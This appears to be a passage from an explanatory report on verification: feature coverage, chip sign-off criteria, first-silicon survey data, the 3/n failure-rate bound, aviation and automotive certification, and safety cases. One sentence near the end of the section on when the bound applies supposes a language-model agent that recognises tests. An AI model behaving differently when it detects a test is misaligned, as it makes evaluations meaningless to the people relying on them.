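Researchers have also tried to count features instead of units, because people can often recognise what a feature responds to, such as a topic or a tone. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, finds these features by learning to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of them, with only a few active at a time. If a feature for medical emergencies has never been active, a tester knows to write prompts about medical emergencies. This partly answers the objection that units have no stated purpose.

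*Less is Enough* (2026) uses this approach to improve training data. It lists the features that matter for a task, finds those that the existing examples don't activate, and generates new examples for them. The paper calls its measure of feature coverage exact, but only because it defines coverage by which features are active. An exact measure in this sense doesn't establish that a model with full feature coverage has fewer faults.

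Like neuron coverage, feature coverage can saturate. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) reports that thousands of prompts activated over 99% of the features in several autoencoders for a model's first layer. Coverage was lower in deeper layers, where some features are very rare or never active. A tester can't easily tell whether such a feature represents an untested situation or nothing at all.

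An autoencoder also learns its features from examples. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), it can't reliably recover a concept that was absent or extremely rare in those examples. If the examples included nobody carrying an umbrella, the autoencoder may have no umbrella feature. Feature coverage would then miss the same kind of situation that people forget to list.

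*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) starts from written requirements and uses a language model only to measure which of them the tests cover. Suppose a prompt asks for a program that sorts a list and rejects negative numbers, and one test supplies a negative number and expects an error. The method measures how surprising the test is to the language model, then measures again with the model's attention directed to the requirement to reject negative numbers. If the surprise falls by enough, the test covers that requirement. Finding an uncovered requirement tells a tester what to test next, but the measurement depends on how accurately the model interprets the requirement, and it doesn't cover requirements missing from the prompt.

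## Deciding when enough has been checked

Engineers could simulate a chip for years, but someone eventually has to decide that it is ready for the factory. Chip makers base this decision, called sign-off, on targets they set earlier in the project. Developers of learned controllers face the same decision, but they often also need the probability that the system will fail in use, which chip sign-off doesn't provide.

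### What a chip team has to show

Open Se Cura's *Signoff Checklist*, from an open-source chip project at Google, sets these targets for the last two stages of verifying a block:

| Target | Second-last stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions proved, where the team uses formal tools | 90% | 100% |
| Nightly random tests passing | 90% | 100%, for at least a week |
| Code coverage | 90% | 100% |
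| Functional coverage | 70% | 100% |
| Open bugs | None of high priority | None |

Other teams accept less than 100% coverage if engineers explain the gaps. Chattar (2020), in *Signoff Criteria for Verification by Thinking Ahead*, gives Arm's target as covering 95% of lines and branches and explaining every one that no test reached.

A team can also waive a target in writing. Engineers at OpenTitan, a project that designs open-source security chips, waived a check on signals that pass between different clocks in the *Ibex Processor Core Checklist*. According to the note beside the waiver, they had no tool set up to check this on a single block, so they left it to the sign-off of the whole chip. Before sign-off, OpenTitan's technical committee arranges a review of the specification, the test plan and the waivers. If someone finds a bug afterwards, the block goes back into development and has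 to pass sign-off again.

Model checkers sometimes run out of time, so teams need a rule for unfinished proofs. Blackmore (2020), in *Pre-silicon digital verification sign-off at Infineon ATV MC*, describes the rule used for a family of car microcontrollers. A property passes if the tool proves it non-vacuously or finds no violation within "a sufficient number of cycles", a number engineers judge from experience. Infineon also counts a coverage bin only if the test that reached it passed, which prevents a team from filling bins with its checker switched off. The teams also plant faults in the design to check whether the testbench detects them.

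Teams also watch how fast new bugs appear. UT Austin's *When Do You Tapeout?* lists criteria that Motorola used in 2001, including a falling bug rate and 40 billion random clock cycles without a bug. The last criterion is that "a certain date on the calendar is reached". If the weekly count of new bugs drops from 30 to 2, the design may be nearly clean, or the tests may have stopped reaching anything new. Engineers can find out which by writing a different kind of test and seeing whether the count rises again.

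### How often the first chip works

Siemens EDA, which sells chip design software, surveys the industry every two years with Wilson Research Group. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens EDA, 2026) covers 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chip (IC/ASIC) projects and the rest on FPGA projects. Only 5% of the IC/ASIC respondents reported that the first manufactured version of their chip was fit for production (first-silicon success), down from 14.4% in 2024.

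Harry Foster, the company's chief scientist for verification, warns against attributing the lower success rate to a single cause, such as a shortage of engineers or larger designs. The survey doesn't establish that any one factor lowered it. He thinks chips have become a different kind of product, with many processors and a lot of software, so more faults come from firmware, power, security and timing as well as from logic.

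The longer trend is harder to interpret because the survey's recruitment method changed. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Foster puts the historical rate at around 30% and the rate in the survey before 2024 at 24%. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that the company recruited participants from industry lists until 2022 and has used an outside sample provider since 2024. Part of the drop from 24% to 14% may therefore reflect who answered. The drop from 14.4% to 5% is better evidence because the recruitment method stayed the same. Even so, many participants skipped some questions in 2024, and Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports particularly high participation from people who work on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators.

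A chip that needs a second version, called a re-spin, has not necessarily harmed anyone, because the team may have found the fault in the first batch before any customer had the chip. An executive at Synopsys, another design software company, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chip makers plan for as many as four re-spins. The 5% figure shows that passing sign-off is a poor predictor of a flawless first chip, but it doesn't measure how many faults reached customers or how serious they were.

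Hagai Arbel, who runs the verification company Vtool, criticizes the targets more directly in Semiconductor Engineering's *When Is Verification Done?* He says that quite a few chips with bugs bad enough to need a re-spin had reached 100% functional and code coverage. This is one executive's impression, but it fits Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), which describes products that fail after coverage has closed and the formal properties have passed. The faults appear where separately checked parts meet, as with the memory-protocol fault among Intel's escapes.

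AI has not yet visibly changed this picture. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants use AI in verification beyond pilot projects, mostly to trace bugs, write tests and analyse coverage, but only 9.0% have integrated it broadly. The survey's definition of AI includes older optimisation methods, and there are no figures from its earlier editions to compare with, so the results can't show whether AI helps first chips succeed. Chattar describes a tool that learned which types of test were most likely to fill several bins. It reached the same average coverage, just under 78%, with 2,650 tests instead of 5,976. This saves computing time, but the tool chose tests for coverage rather than for their ability to find bugs.

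### From coverage to a failure rate

A team reaches closure when it has met every target in its plan. Residual risk is the chance that the system still fails in use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that a self-driving car can reach 100% coverage while its residual risk remains unknown. There is no general way to convert coverage into a failure rate.

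To estimate the rate, testers need independent runs drawn at random from the conditions the system will meet in use. If the system fails in a fraction p of such runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. With 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

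The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not a best estimate of it. A controller that fails on average once in 1,000 runs still has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so the simulated car that passed 1,000 runs and then failed its proof may well have had a real fault. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the team then fixes the fault, it has a new controller and must restart the count of runs.

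Judged by test statistics alone, chip sign-off establishes very little. Even if we generously treat each of Motorola's 40 billion clean cycles as an independent sample of ordinary use, the chip could still make an error as often as once in 13 billion cycles, or every 13 seconds at a billion cycles per second. Chip makers trust such a chip because they know how it is built and have proved parts of it correct. Neural network developers have less of this knowledge, so they depend more on the statistics.

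### When the bound no longer applies

The tests that fill coverage bins are usually not representative. Zhao and colleagues write the overall failure rate as a sum over types of scenario:

θ = θ₁Op₁ + θ₂Op₂ + …

Here θ₁ is the failure rate in the first type of scenario and Op₁ is that type's share of real driving. Suppose a team tests a car 500 times in fog and 500 times in clear weather, and it fails five times, always in fog. Fog makes up 1% of real driving, so it contributes about 1% × 1% = 0.01% to the overall failure rate. The 500 clean runs in clear weather only put an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate there. The overall rate could therefore be as high as about 0.6%, and most of that uncertainty comes from clear weather, which seemed too easy to test further. The raw result of five failures in 1,000 runs shows neither the overall rate nor the main source of uncertainty.

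Targeted tests are supposed to make up for this by finding more faults, but Zhao and colleagues show that it depends on where the faults are. Take two faults that each cause a failure in one drive in 10,000. A team can afford 1,000 tests, and either draws them at random from real driving or runs 50 in each of 20 scenarios. Their model gives these chances of finding the fault:

| Where the fault lies | Random drives | 50 tests per scenario |
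|---|---|---|
| In a scenario that makes up 0.1% of driving, where the car fails 1 time in 10 | 9.5% | 99.5% |
| In a scenario that makes up 50% of driving, where the car fails 1 time in 5,000 | 9.5% | 1% |

Finding more faults doesn't always make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix dozens of these and hardly change the failure rate.

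The bound also depends on the environment. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) assumes a constant failure rate only for a finished version of a car in unchanging conditions, and gives moving to another country as an example of a change in conditions. For example, a car that fails on 1% of snowy drives and never otherwise has a failure rate of 0.01% where it snows on 1% of drives, and 0.2% where it snows on 20% of them.

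According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a claim about reliability only if they were run on the software version the claim is about, and data from before a learned component was retrained will probably not carry over because nobody can explain what the retraining changed. Developers could reuse the old test results if they proved that both versions always choose the same action, but they can rarely prove this after retraining. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites statistical methods that reuse some of the old data when the assessor has reason to think the new version is an improvement.

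These methods belong to conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with what the assessor already believes and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before testing, that a controller fails at most once in ten million runs. To become 95% sure that it fails at most once in a million, the assessor needs about 830,000 clean runs instead of three million. The assessor can rely on the smaller number only if there are good reasons for the initial 90%, which might come from a proof or a record from a similar system but not from the developer's optimism.

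A simulator makes it practical to run many tests, but engineers then have to show that the car fails about as often in simulation as on the road. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. After the engineers improve the simulator, the car has 58 near-misses in 2,000 simulated runs, which meets the 95% requirement. The team can then run 50,000 simulations to measure the simulated rate very precisely, although the real rate may still be up to two points away. This method works for near-misses, but if crashes happen once in a million drives, 500 road tests would almost certainly include none, so they couldn't show whether the simulated crash rate is right.

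It is hard even to define a representative run for a language model agent, because users keep finding new tasks for it and some try to make it misbehave. If the agent can recognise a test, the 3/n bound doesn't apply to real use, however many clean runs there are.

### What certification asks for

Aviation authorities generally expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Under the 3/n rule, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. For design faults, certifiers therefore ask mainly for evidence about how engineers developed and checked the system.

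DO-254, the guidance for airborne electronic hardware since 2000, assigns each piece of hardware a level from A to E according to how bad a failure would be. Engineers have to write down requirements and trace each one to the part of the design that implements it, so they can find which requirement any block in the chip serves. They also have to show by test or analysis that the design meets each requirement. At levels A and B they need additional evidence, which can include formal proofs or a measure of how thoroughly the tests exercised each element of the design.

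Nobody can trace a requirement to a particular weight in a network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance, which partly makes up for this with evidence about data and training. The applicant defines the conditions in which the network will operate, shows that the data represent them, and tests the trained model on data kept separate from training. The applicant must then check that the version installed in the aircraft still performs as the trained one did. This check resembles equivalence checking but is less strict. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

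A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for machine learning in aircraft that was still a draft in 2025. It is meant to give manufacturers an accepted way to meet certification requirements, much as DO-254 does for hardware.

Car makers have ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles published in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification" and not yet a full international standard, which takes longer to issue and needs more agreement. Salako and Muhammad describe how it fits with related documents. ISO 26262 covers parts that malfunction, such as a sensor with a broken cable. It rates each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it, and the rating determines how strict the checks must be. ISO 21448 covers systems that do harm although nothing is broken,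 such as a working camera system that doesn't recognise a person in a costume. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI components. UL 4600 helps assessors examine the evidence for an autonomous vehicle before deployment.

DO-254 and the newer guidance for learned components are both based on the premise that a careful process leads to a safe product. For hardware, decades of certified equipment support that premise. Learned components have a much shorter record in safety-critical roles, and a team can handle the data carefully and still produce a network with a fault that nobody finds.

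### Building the safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment, with evidence for each step. It is where developers bring proofs, coverage and field data together. For a cruise controller, the argument might rest on this inequality:

P(crash) ≤ P(an assumption fails) + P(crash while every assumption holds)

A proof about the closed loop makes the second term close to zero, apart from possible bugs in the verifier or differences between the model and the running code, but it doesn't reduce the first term. Suppose the proof assumes that the measured gap to the car ahead is never wrong by more than a metre, and the team finds no larger error in 10,000 representative drives. The assumption could still fail in 0.03% of drives, so the case can't support a crash rate below that, however good the proof is. Many of these errors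 would be harmless, but the proof doesn't cover them.

Coverage also helps with the first term, because a list of bins for rain, tunnels, dirty lenses and trailers gives the team places to look for larger errors. It can't supply a probability. Salako and Muhammad mention Assurance 2.0, an approach that also requires the people making the argument to deal explicitly with "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false. An empty bin for dirty lenses would be a good place to look for a defeater.

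Field data can mislead if the records are too coarse. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. In their example, the monitor gets four of 50,000 decisions wrong, twice intervening when it didn't need to and twice failing to intervene when it should have. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't distinguish unnecessary interventions from missed hazards. They find that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. Better records are also hard to get. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the team has to use a simulation to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

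The weakest part of a safety case is usually the assumption that the model or the tests match the real world. The racing car's equations left out reflections, and a specification at Intel was incomplete. Both teams needed better evidence that the model or the specification was right, which a stronger proof would not have provided.

Some of that evidence can only come from use, so a team may have to deploy the system before the case is complete. Salako and Muhammad cite a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with limited operation and expands as safe driving accumulates. At each stage, the company has to use its record so far to justify only the next stretch of driving. After 100,000 representative trips without a crash, the 3/n bound is 3 in 100,000, so the next 1,000 trips should produce at most 0.03 crashes on average, while the next million could produce up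 to 30 on average. A company that retrains its controller between stages would have to justify relying on the earlier record or go back to a small fleet.
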